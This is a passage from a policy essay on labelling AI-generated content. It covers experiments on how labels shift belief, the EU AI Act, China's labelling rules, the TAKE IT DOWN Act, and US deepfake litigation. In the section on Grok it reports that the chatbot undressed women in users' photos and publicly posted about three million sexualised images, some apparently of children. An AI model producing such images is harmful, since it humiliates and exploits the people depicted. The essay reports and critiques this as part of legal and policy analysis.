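Participants mostly treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. Labels helped slightly with false claims that came with AI images, which participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But participants also became more doubtful of true claims with AI images and more trusting of false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, labels didn't make people better judges. On a standard measure of how well people tell true from false, where zero means guessing, the control group scored 0.47 and the labelled groups 0.41, a difference that only just reached statistical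 significance.

This result is open to a fair objection, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues paired AI images with equal numbers of true and false claims, so the label carried no information about truth. If most AI images in someone's feed came with false claims, treating the label as a warning would be a decent shortcut. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they took false ones and rewrote the captions to make them true. They acknowledge that few news organisations currently illustrate stories with realistic AI images.

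But the objection applies only to the AI images, not to the false claims with human-made photographs, which became more believable when other posts carried labels. Some of these claims were of a kind fact-checkers see constantly, such as a real picture offered as proof of an unknown species at Chernobyl. Ami Vitale's photographs from Guinea-Bissau, which circulated with a false story, would carry no AI label either.

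Even so, about 76% of those who had seen the labels would like them on real platforms. But 67% of the group with a perfectly accurate system said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. The question may have led them to say this, but the result suggests that many of them didn't fully trust the system, even though its labels were guiding their answers.

Before the survey, the team held focus groups with 18 people, who ran into the same difficulty as the photo editors Campbell interviewed. A few thought minor AI edits needed no label because people have used filters for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, since nobody can easily measure whether a subtle change has altered a picture's meaning. Most ended up wanting a label on all AI-generated images, after failing to agree on which pictures were innocent and which were contentious.

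### What happens to pictures without a label

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), designed an experiment mainly to measure this side effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with authentic news photographs, and asked whether the events shown had taken place. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading", depending on the group.

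Both labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the images they were on, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The experiment compared a process-based label with a combined one, because the small print under "Misleading" said that the post contained media generated with artificial intelligence and might be misleading. The similar results therefore don't show that a process-based label works as well as a purely harm-based one. It's still a little surprising that adding the warning made no difference, given what Wittenberg and colleagues found. Some participants may have read only the heading, or the word "Misleading" may be weak in German too.

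People who had seen labels on other pictures rated unlabelled pictures as 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, an increase about a fifth of the size of the direct effect. The increase was clearer for authentic photographs than for unlabelled AI images, where it was smaller and not statistically significant. If that pattern is right, much of the side effect is harmless or even good, because people were believing real photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to be sure.

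Their human-made pictures were all honest, however, while some of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' were misleading. Together, the two experiments suggest that people treat a missing label as a mild endorsement, which is welcome for an honest photograph but not for a cheap fake or a photograph with a false caption.

How much this matters depends on how many misleading posts a platform labels. *Unspectacular Feed* reports an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard AI signals received a label. Among deepfakes that experts had identified, 33% had one. A March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, summarised in IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's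 generator that Instagram recognised, because Meta had recorded their origin in a metadata field that those three platforms apparently don't read.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a label lowered an AI image's perceived authenticity by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unlabelled images gained 0.019. If a platform labels a share *c* of all its misleading images, a rough calculation suggests that total belief in them falls only if 0.091*c* is greater than 0.019(1 − *c*), which requires *c* to be above about 17%. A platform that labels 33% of its deepfakes is well above that threshold if it has no other misleading images. If it also has one misleading photograph made without AI for every deepfake, it labels only about 17% of the total, and total belief stays roughly the same. This assumes that every misleading image gains equally from having no label, which nobody has established, but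 it shows why a label limited to AI works less well where misleading images made without AI are common.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) did not find these effects in the two experiments on political images reported in *It Works When It Works*. Labels changed whether people thought a human had made the picture, but not whether they thought it was true or said they would engage with it. The total effect on later unlabelled AI images was close to zero. Sanderson and colleagues think two effects cancelled out, because labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic by comparison but also made people more suspicious in general. The result for labelled images is what a designer of process-based labels would hope for, since viewers learned how a picture was made and drew no further conclusion. Most other evidence on images suggests that viewers do draw further conclusions. Labels may have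 had less effect on belief here because viewers were already wary of political pictures.

### Arguments, articles and pictures

Labels seem to have less effect on persuasive text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate participants judged the messages to be, or how willing they were to share them. Of the participants told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, so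 they hadn't overlooked the label.

The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, to make any effect of labels easier to detect. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was still only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a large effect is unlikely. However, the researchers called the model an "expert", which may have offset some distrust.

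Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) got a slightly different result in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a study of 3,861 British adults drawn from a random sample of addresses. Participants read an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For some, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it.

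An argument can persuade readers no matter who wrote it, because they can weigh the reasons themselves. People believe a photograph of an event largely because someone must have been there to take it, and an AI label removes that reason. This would explain why labels lower belief in pictures more reliably than they make arguments less persuasive. A rule requiring labels on AI-written campaign messages may therefore inform voters without making them less likely to be persuaded.

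When a picture is the only evidence for an event, it is fairly reasonable for readers to infer from an "AI-generated" label that the event probably didn't happen. That inference is a mistake when the picture only illustrates a claim that has other support, or when AI just removed a speck of dust from a real photograph. Readers can't tell from the label which case applies. Google reached a similar view in a case study summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. Google recommends prominent labels where deceptive content carries a high risk of harm, but thinks a label showing only whether AI was used can undermine people's ability to judge what to trust.

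In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, belief fell most when a label both said how content was made and warned that it may mislead. But before a platform can apply such a label, someone has to decide that the content is misleading, as the Oversight Board did with the video of the Scottish councillor. A process-based label doesn't require that decision, so readers have to judge for themselves, knowing only that AI was used.

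## The EU's labelling duty and its exception for standard editing

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required process-based labels on some AI-made content. It places duties on "providers", who build AI systems and put them on the market, and on "deployers", who use those systems in their work. A platform that only carries other people's posts is neither. People who use AI for purely personal purposes aren't deployers, so a hobbyist's unlabelled deepfake may fall outside the law.

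Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect but viewers don't see. Deployers must also tell people that an image, recording or video is a deepfake, at the latest when they first see or hear it. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it but can do so without spoiling the work, for example in the opening credits.

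Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception strictly. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and any substantive AI rewrite after the editor signs off cancels the exception. This is a process rule, because it depends on whether AI wrote the text and whether a human checked it, not on whether the text is true. A weather service must label an accurate AI-written storm warning that nobody reviewed, but a newspaper needn't label an AI-written article that still contains mistakes after a proper review.

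All three duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market before August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), this amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. Providers of new systems got no extra time, and neither did deployers.

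The Commission doesn't require labels on deepfakes made before 2 August, but for text it also considers the date of publication. A company that made a deepfake in July and released it in October apparently didn't have to label it, but would have had to label an unreviewed AI-written article with the same dates.

### When an edit is too small to mark

Without its exceptions, the provider's duty would depend only on how content is made. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the duty doesn't apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or if it does not "substantially alter" the input or its semantics (roughly, its meaning).

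The Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond that if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission also considers these three factors when judging whether an alteration is substantial, which it says must be assessed case by case. So a provider has to assess an edit's effect to find out whether a rule about process applies.

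The Commission's examples settle some cases that caused trouble elsewhere. Removing dust spots left by a dirty lens or sensor needs no mark, although removing such specks got photographers' pictures labelled "Made with AI" on Instagram. But a provider must mark a picture if its tool changes a person's skin colour, or changes the picture's message through extreme darkening or recolouring. AI versions of *Time*'s O.J. Simpson cover and the Luxor puddle would therefore need marks. The news agencies' bans on adding and removing objects never dealt well with those two pictures, so I think the Commission's test is an improvement here, though words like "minor" and "extreme" are still vague.

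Other examples are harder to follow. The Commission counts converting a black-and-white picture to colour as a minor edit, although the software has to guess the colours and could easily make a dark puddle red. It also exempts "deleting and obscuring backgrounds", which often have people in them, but says that removing a person needs a mark if it changes the picture's meaning and substance.

A bigger difficulty is that the provider has to make these judgments, or build software to make them. A company that sells an object eraser doesn't know whether the man its customer erased was a tourist or a witness to a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to expecting a model to judge how people will use its output. The exemption also applies edit by edit, so a tool that makes both trivial and serious changes only has to mark the serious ones. A cautious provider will probably mark everything,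 which would satisfy the law, but a platform that turned every hidden mark into a visible label would repeat Instagram's mistake.

### When AI content falsely appears authentic

The AI Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles "existing" people, animals, things, places or events. It must also look "authentic or truthful" to someone when it isn't. The deployer's duty therefore depends on both how the content was made and whether it could give a false impression.

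The Commission interprets the definition broadly. "Existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented doctor counts, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The deployer needn't intend to deceive anyone. Content may also count if it would fool children or elderly people, provided the deployer can foresee that they will see it. Meta's 2020 policy, by contrast, used an average viewer as its standard.

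The phrase "authentic or truthful" means that either kind of false appearance is enough. Suppose a campaign uses AI to dub a candidate's speech accurately into Spanish, in her own voice. The dub is truthful, since she holds the views it expresses, but it isn't authentic, because she never spoke those words in Spanish. On a literal reading, the campaign has made a deepfake, even though the dub misleads listeners only about how it was made. If that were the whole test, the requirement of a false appearance would add very little, because almost any realistic AI picture looks like a photograph.

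The Commission avoids this result by considering context. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deepfake but isn't decisive, and the audience's expectations also matter. A film that puts real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city is not a deepfake. Nor is a car advertisement with a generated landscape, as long as it doesn't mislead viewers about the car. But an AI image that makes a product look better than it is can be a deepfake. A food photographer who achieves the same effect with glue and lighting has no duty under Article 50, though ordinary consumer law still applies to both images.

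### Four edits

The two tests can give different answers for the same picture, because one determines whether the provider must add a hidden mark and the other determines whether the deployer must add a visible label. The table applies both tests to edits made with AI.

| Edit | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | No, if it improves clarity without changing the meaning | Usually no |
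| Deleting a passer-by | Only if it changes the meaning and substance | Usually no, but news pictures may differ |
| Changing a sky | Not named: minor colour correction is exempt, and a replacement probably is not | Not named: depends on what the picture is for |
| Swapping a face | Yes | Yes, if the result looks real |

Noise removal is the easiest of these edits to classify, unless the noise is part of the story. If a reporter interviews a minister while a crowd shouts outside, an AI filter might leave listeners thinking the street was quiet. Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan (2025) gave almost this example in *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza*, the first draft of the EU's code of practice on labelling. Their list of small edits that could need disclosure included noise removal that seems to put an interviewee in a different setting. The final code's rules for deployers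 don't contain that list. In principle, the edit would still fall outside the exemption in the Commission's guidelines, which covers noise removal only when it doesn't change the meaning. But the company that made the filter can't know whether the noise in a particular recording matters to the meaning.

In its guidelines, the Commission gives "removing passerby" as an example of an edit to background details that may be too insignificant to create a deepfake. It adds that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images, beyond standard editorial practice, may affect whether viewers see them as authentic. A photo desk would have to consult its own code to judge what is standard, and AP's code forbids every removal. If Narciso Contreras had used AI to erase the video camera from his picture of a Syrian fighter, he would have been well outside editorial practice. But the guidelines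 don't make clear whether erasing a camera in the corner is "substantial" editing.

The guidelines don't mention skies. A photographer who only brightens the sky can rely on the exemption for minor colour adjustments. A replacement sky is new content, so it can't be standard editing. It would escape the marking duty only if it didn't substantially alter the picture, which seems hard to argue when "style" is one of the things that count. The Commission accepts replaced backgrounds in product advertising without a visible label when the purpose is clearly aesthetic. A hotel that swaps grey clouds for blue sky could try to rely on this, although guests may reasonably think the weather is part of the product. In a news picture of a wildfire or an air raid, the sky may be the main evidence of what happened, so replacing it would probably make the picture a deepfake.

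The Commission's guidelines list face replacement among the changes that need a hidden mark, whether or not it changes the meaning of the content, a condition that does apply to object removal. If a documentary maker uses AI to blur a witness's face, the AI provider needn't mark the result, but the provider must mark it if she replaces the face with a synthetic one. The visible label depends on whether the face falsely appears authentic, so an obviously absurd swap might not need one.

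These answers are the Commission's opinion. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### What the code of practice adds

The final code mostly covers how to mark and label content, and leaves the question of which edits count to the law and the guidelines. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, generally ask providers for two hidden marks, one in digitally signed metadata and the other a watermark in the content itself, meant to survive if someone strips out the metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) needs no watermark, because watermarking is too unreliable at that length.

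Deployers who sign the code use an icon built around the letters "AI". The EU offers free versions that add "generated" for wholly artificial content or "modified" for partly altered content, after user tests found that adding a plain word made the icon clearer. The code also encourages deployers to say what they modified, such as a face. These details help address the complaint that a single AI label doesn't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one.

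Bontcheva and colleagues say that the label is meant to tell people only that content is artificial or that AI altered it, not whether it is trustworthy. That is the purpose of a process-based label, but experiments suggest that many viewers will treat it as a judgment of trustworthiness anyway.

Signing the code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had done so by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, while everyone else has to show that their own methods are adequate.

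### China's broader rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesised with AI. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, whether or not the content could mislead anyone. People who post such content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. This duty has no exception for private individuals or unrealistic pictures, so someone who posts an AI-generated picture of a dragon must label it.

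The duty on providers to add a visible label is a little less absolute. It applies to services listed in China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", such as face swapping and voice imitation, and those rules refer to services that may confuse the public. A provider may also supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

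Unlike the EU, China has no general exemption for standard editing. Its deep synthesis rules explicitly cover image enhancement and restoration, so an AI tool that cleans up a grainy photograph may well need to add a hidden label. A face swap plainly falls under the rules, and deleting a passer-by or replacing a sky probably does too. The rules don't require anyone to judge whether an edit changes the picture's meaning.

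Chinese platforms also have to check posts. If a file's metadata shows that AI made it, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user has declared AI use, the platform labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected. This scale of certainty is a sensible addition because most rules assume that somebody knows how the content was made, but a platform could still label a genuine photograph as suspected.

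### What an authority has to prove

A European authority can check a provider fairly directly by generating pictures with the provider's system and running them through the detection tool that the provider must make available. If the provider claims an exemption for an edit, the two sides have to argue about whether the edit changed the picture's meaning, but the authority can at least compare the picture before and after.

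A case against a deployer requires more proof. The authority has to show that the deployer used AI in a professional capacity, that the result would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the foreseeable audience, and that the deployer didn't disclose the use of AI clearly and in time. It doesn't have to prove intent or harm, or find anyone who was fooled. Proving the use of AI may be the hardest part if the hidden marks are gone, since the deployer may be the only one with the original file.

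To show that someone in China broke the labelling rule by posting AI content, the authority needs to prove only that AI made the content and that the label is missing. Officials don't have to argue about false appearances, but they face the same technical problem of tracing how the content was made. A breach is therefore almost no evidence of harm. The Commission at least connects the European duties to deception, impersonation and fraud, although a deployer can break the rules without causing any of them.

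Neither labelling regime covers a fake made without AI, such as the looped clip of President Biden. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and one measure it suggests is prominently marking realistic but false images, audio and video, whatever tool made them. The Commission itself points out this difference. But marking is one option among several, and the platform has to find the content first.

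Breaching Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Under the Digital Omnibus, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that ignore its decisions.

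Article 50 is too new to have much of an enforcement record, and its marking duty has applied to providers of older systems only since 2 December 2026. China's measures leave penalties to existing laws. In April 2025, months before the measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration made missing labels one target of a national campaign against AI misuse.

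## Deepfake laws on intimate images and on elections

A company that publishes a realistic fake nude of a real woman can satisfy Article 50 by labelling it as AI-made. The label does little to help her, because people can still humiliate her with a picture they know is fake. A fake video of a candidate, however, does most of its damage when people believe it. American legislators have passed laws against both. Federal judges have blocked several of the election laws, but the main federal law on intimate images is in force.

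### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without the consent of the person shown, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. It covers real images as well as fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person, made with software, AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means", that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one.

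This is formally a mixed rule, but its test for how an image was made excludes almost nothing. A teenager who uses Photoshop to paste a classmate's face onto a pornographic photograph has made a digital forgery, and so has one who uses a "nudify" app. Congress therefore avoided the gap that left the looped Biden video outside Meta's 2020 policy.

The requirement that the fake look real suits a law against deception better than a law against humiliation. The test is how a reasonable person would see the picture "as a whole", so a publisher who printed "AI-generated" across a fake nude could argue that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, even though the woman in it may be just as humiliated. Courts will have to decide whether a watermark or caption is part of the whole.

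The Act defines consent as a conscious and voluntary authorisation free from force, fraud or coercion. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one other person, does not count as consent to its publication. For real images of adults, the test is instead whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody created or obtained the picture. That test makes little sense for a forgery, which may start from a photograph on a public profile.

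To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove both that the adult didn't consent and that the publisher intended harm or the publication caused it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. When the person shown is a minor, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. Much less is needed to trigger a platform's duty to remove an image.

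| | Crime of publishing a forgery of an adult | Platform's duty to remove an image |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person did not consent to publication | The person states a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual |
| Harm | Intended or actual | Not required |
| Matters of public concern | Exempt | No exemption |
| What the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially | Exempt | No exemption |
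| Penalty | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Civil penalty of $53,088 per violation |

The person shown, or an authorised representative, signs the removal request and says where the image is. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it, and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. How the image was made no longer matters at this stage.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, after platforms had been given a year to prepare. The penalty in the table comes from Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and suggests numbering each request so that people can track it. The agency has also opened a complaints website and sent warning letters, according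 to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. Prosecutors could use the criminal provisions as soon as the act became law, and Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* dates the first conviction to April 2026.

Victims who want damages get less help, because the Act creates no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* says it is unsettled whether that law covers forgeries. In the Act, Congress wrote a separate offence for forgeries, which suggests that it saw them as different from real images. But it also defined a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", so lawyers can argue either way.

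### Consent instead of "photoshop"

The Oversight Board had already recommended consent as the test in July 2024, in a decision on two explicit AI images of female public figures. An image on Instagram showed a nude woman who resembled an Indian public figure. Another, in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a man groping a nude woman who resembled an American public figure. Meta removed the second image automatically because it had added it to a bank of known violations. It closed a user's report about the first without reviewing it, and took that image down only after the Board picked the case.

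Both images broke a Meta rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The Board thought "photoshop" was too narrow a word for pictures that a generator had made from scratch. It also wanted Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual". A fake nude can be flattering and still be made without the woman's consent. Finally, the Board wanted Meta to move the rule from its policy on bullying to its policy on sexual exploitation.

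The Board thought a label would not remedy the harm, because the harm came from people sharing and looking at the images, not only from people believing they were real. Less than six months earlier, it had recommended labeling altered videos like the one of Biden rather than removing them. The two decisions are consistent if Meta's purpose is to prevent deception in the case of the Biden video and sexual humiliation in the case of the intimate images.

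But a moderator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. Meta had relied on press coverage as a sign that the American woman hadn't, and most victims of fake nudes never appear in the press. The Board suggested treating AI generation itself as a sign of non-consent, and repeated the request in June 2026. This treats the way an image was made as evidence of the offence rather than as the offence itself. The inference will sometimes be wrong, since some adult performers sell AI-made pictures of themselves, but they can tell Meta so. Requiring every victim to prove that she never agreed would be much worse.

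### Grok and the move to banning tools

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often replied in public with a picture of the woman in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited image generation in those replies to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026, it said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

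The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have dealt with only part of this, even if the removal duty had already applied in January. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a woman whom Grok had put in a string bikini generally had no claim. The Act also bans publishing a forgery but not making one, so a man who generated nudes of a colleague and kept them to himself committed no offence under it. And it requires platforms to look for identical copies of a reported image, but anyone with access to Grok could repeat the request and get a slightly different picture, which the woman would have had to find and report separately.

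Who published the pictures is also debatable. A user typed the request, but xAI's software generated the image and posted it from Grok's account. The offence applies to a "person" who knowingly publishes such pictures, and Congress probably had vindictive former partners in mind rather than chatbots.

The British government responded with rules that apply before publication. In February 2026 it brought into force an offence of creating, or asking someone else to create, an intimate image of an adult without their consent. Parliament had passed the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government had also promised in December 2025 to ban nudification tools. In January 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the government would use the Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise the supply of tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images. Ofcom, the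 media regulator, opened an investigation into X under existing online safety law.

The creation offence covers the case of the colleague's phone in law, but police will rarely learn what someone generates in private. A tool ban is easier to enforce because apps that offer to "undress anyone" advertise openly. But the ban depends on what a tool was "designed" to do, and xAI could say that it designed Grok as a general-purpose assistant, which can also write emails and summarise articles. If Parliament instead banned every tool capable of making a fake nude, the ban would also cover Photoshop.

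Minnesota took a different approach with HF 1606, in force since 1 August 2026. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, it bans technology that generates a realistic "intimate part" that wasn't in the original image, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The test is what the software did to the picture, so a general-purpose chatbot can break the law as easily as a specialised app.

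xAI filed its complaint on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. Coleman (2026), in *Musk's X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, reports the company's complaint that the fines would apply to deepfakes that needn't be sexual or even suggestive. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

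Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in September. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him on the "undisputed harm" of nudification technology, but he based his decision mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later, so the ruling does little to settle whether a state may ban such tools. xAI, which told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota out of concern about fines, appealed the day of the ruling.

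xAI is probably right that Minnesota's wording covers some harmless pictures. Whether that matters depends on how many there are and what people lose. Software that adds realistic nudity to photographs of real people seems a similar case to New York's coverless magazines, where a ban costs innocent people little. An adult who wants a nude picture of himself can take one. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt most safeguards inside AI models, accept a ban on nudes.

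### Objections to the intimate-image laws

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), the lawyer Jess Miers accepts that non-consensual intimate images are a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's weak point is its removal duty. Platforms risk a civil penalty if they remove too little but are immune from liability if they remove too much in good faith. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest it. A cautious company with 48 hours to decide will remove whatever people report.

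The lack of an exemption for matters of public concern makes this worse. In July 2025, the cartoon *South Park* broadcast a realistic fake of President Trump walking naked through a desert. A viewer charged with a crime for posting the clip would have a strong defence, because it is political satire. But the removal section has no exemption for satire that would apply if Trump asked a platform to take the clip down. In March, he had told Congress, perhaps jokingly, that he planned to use the law himself. A real documentary photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners raises the same difficulty.

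A short deadline for removal is justified because delay harms victims, and an image can spread through a school in an afternoon. But this doesn't justify the lack of any exemption or appeal. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and let the poster contest the removal afterwards.

The criminal offence has stronger legal support. The Illinois Supreme Court in 2019 and the Minnesota Supreme Court in 2020 upheld state laws against publishing real intimate images without consent, and neither law required proof that the publisher meant harm. But both decisions relied heavily on privacy, and a forgery reveals no private fact about anyone. To extend them to fakes, a court would have to accept that people also have a strong interest in not having others put them on sexual display. That seems right, and it explains why labelling an image as fake doesn't help, but it would be a new step for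 American law.

### California's two election laws

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

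The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute election material. Its main ban, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), covered "materially deceptive" content that portrays a candidate doing or saying something they didn't do or say, if the content is "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered fakes about election officials and voting machines that might undermine confidence in a result. Content was materially deceptive if somebody had intentionally created or altered it digitally and a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. Ordinary editing counted, so the part of this mixed rule about how content is made was very broad, as in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

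The second law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so he did not need to decide whether it violated free speech. Congress, unlike a state, can override Section 230, so this ruling doesn't directly threaten the federal duty to remove intimate images. California appealed, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee are asking the appeals court to keep the law blocked.

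A federal court struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds. Because the law restricted political speech based on its content, California had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest but objected to the means. He agreed that deepfakes can deceive voters, and cited the robocalls that imitated Biden's voice in New Hampshire.

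### Falsehood without proof of harm

Much of Mendez's order concerns what a state must show beyond the fact that a statement is false. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects even some deliberate lies, in a case about a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. States can punish fraud if a victim relied on the lie and lost something, and they can let people sue for defamation that damaged their own reputations. AB 2839 required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, without any reliance or actual injury. It also let almost anyone who received the content sue, even if it hadn't fooled them.

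Judge Mendez doubted that anyone could apply the likelihood test. A satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might alienate some voters but please her supporters, so whether it harms her prospects depends on who watches it. When Mendez asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody that had prompted the dispute, the lawyer took no position. Mendez held that the law was unconstitutionally vague as well as too broad.

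He was more persuasive about "electoral prospects" than about "reputation". Courts routinely decide whether a statement damages someone's reputation, and a clip of a mayor taking a bribe isn't a hard case. Nobody has comparable experience deciding which clips change how people vote.

The law also penalised damaging fakes but not flattering ones. A campaign could publish a fake video of its candidate rescuing a child, but its opponents couldn't publish one of him hurting a child. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination. His reasoning makes such laws hard to draft, because a law limited to fakes that harm a candidate favours one side of an argument, and removing that limit would mean punishing speech only for being false.

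California argued that AB 2839 applied only to content presented as an authentic record, and that parodists could protect themselves with a disclaimer. But the disclaimer had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez said it would "kill the joke". He added that a smaller disclaimer wouldn't have saved the clause, because California would still have required labels on satire but not on fakes made to deceive.

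He thought several narrower laws might survive. California could target lies that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Or it could limit the right to sue to candidates harmed by a fake.

The judge also preferred fact-checking and counter-speech to any ban. California's expert had testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast to correct. The plaintiffs' expert replied that platforms were already using scalable tools such as X's Community Notes and Grok. Mendez held that California hadn't shown that such alternatives were inadequate. He assigned the burden of proof fairly, but he was optimistic about corrections. On Facebook, ratings of the Biden video hadn't carried over to copies with new captions, and in experiments even a "False" label reduces belief only modestly.

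His injunction protects only the named plaintiffs, so Californians outside the case can't rely on it, though they could ask a court to follow its reasoning.

### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

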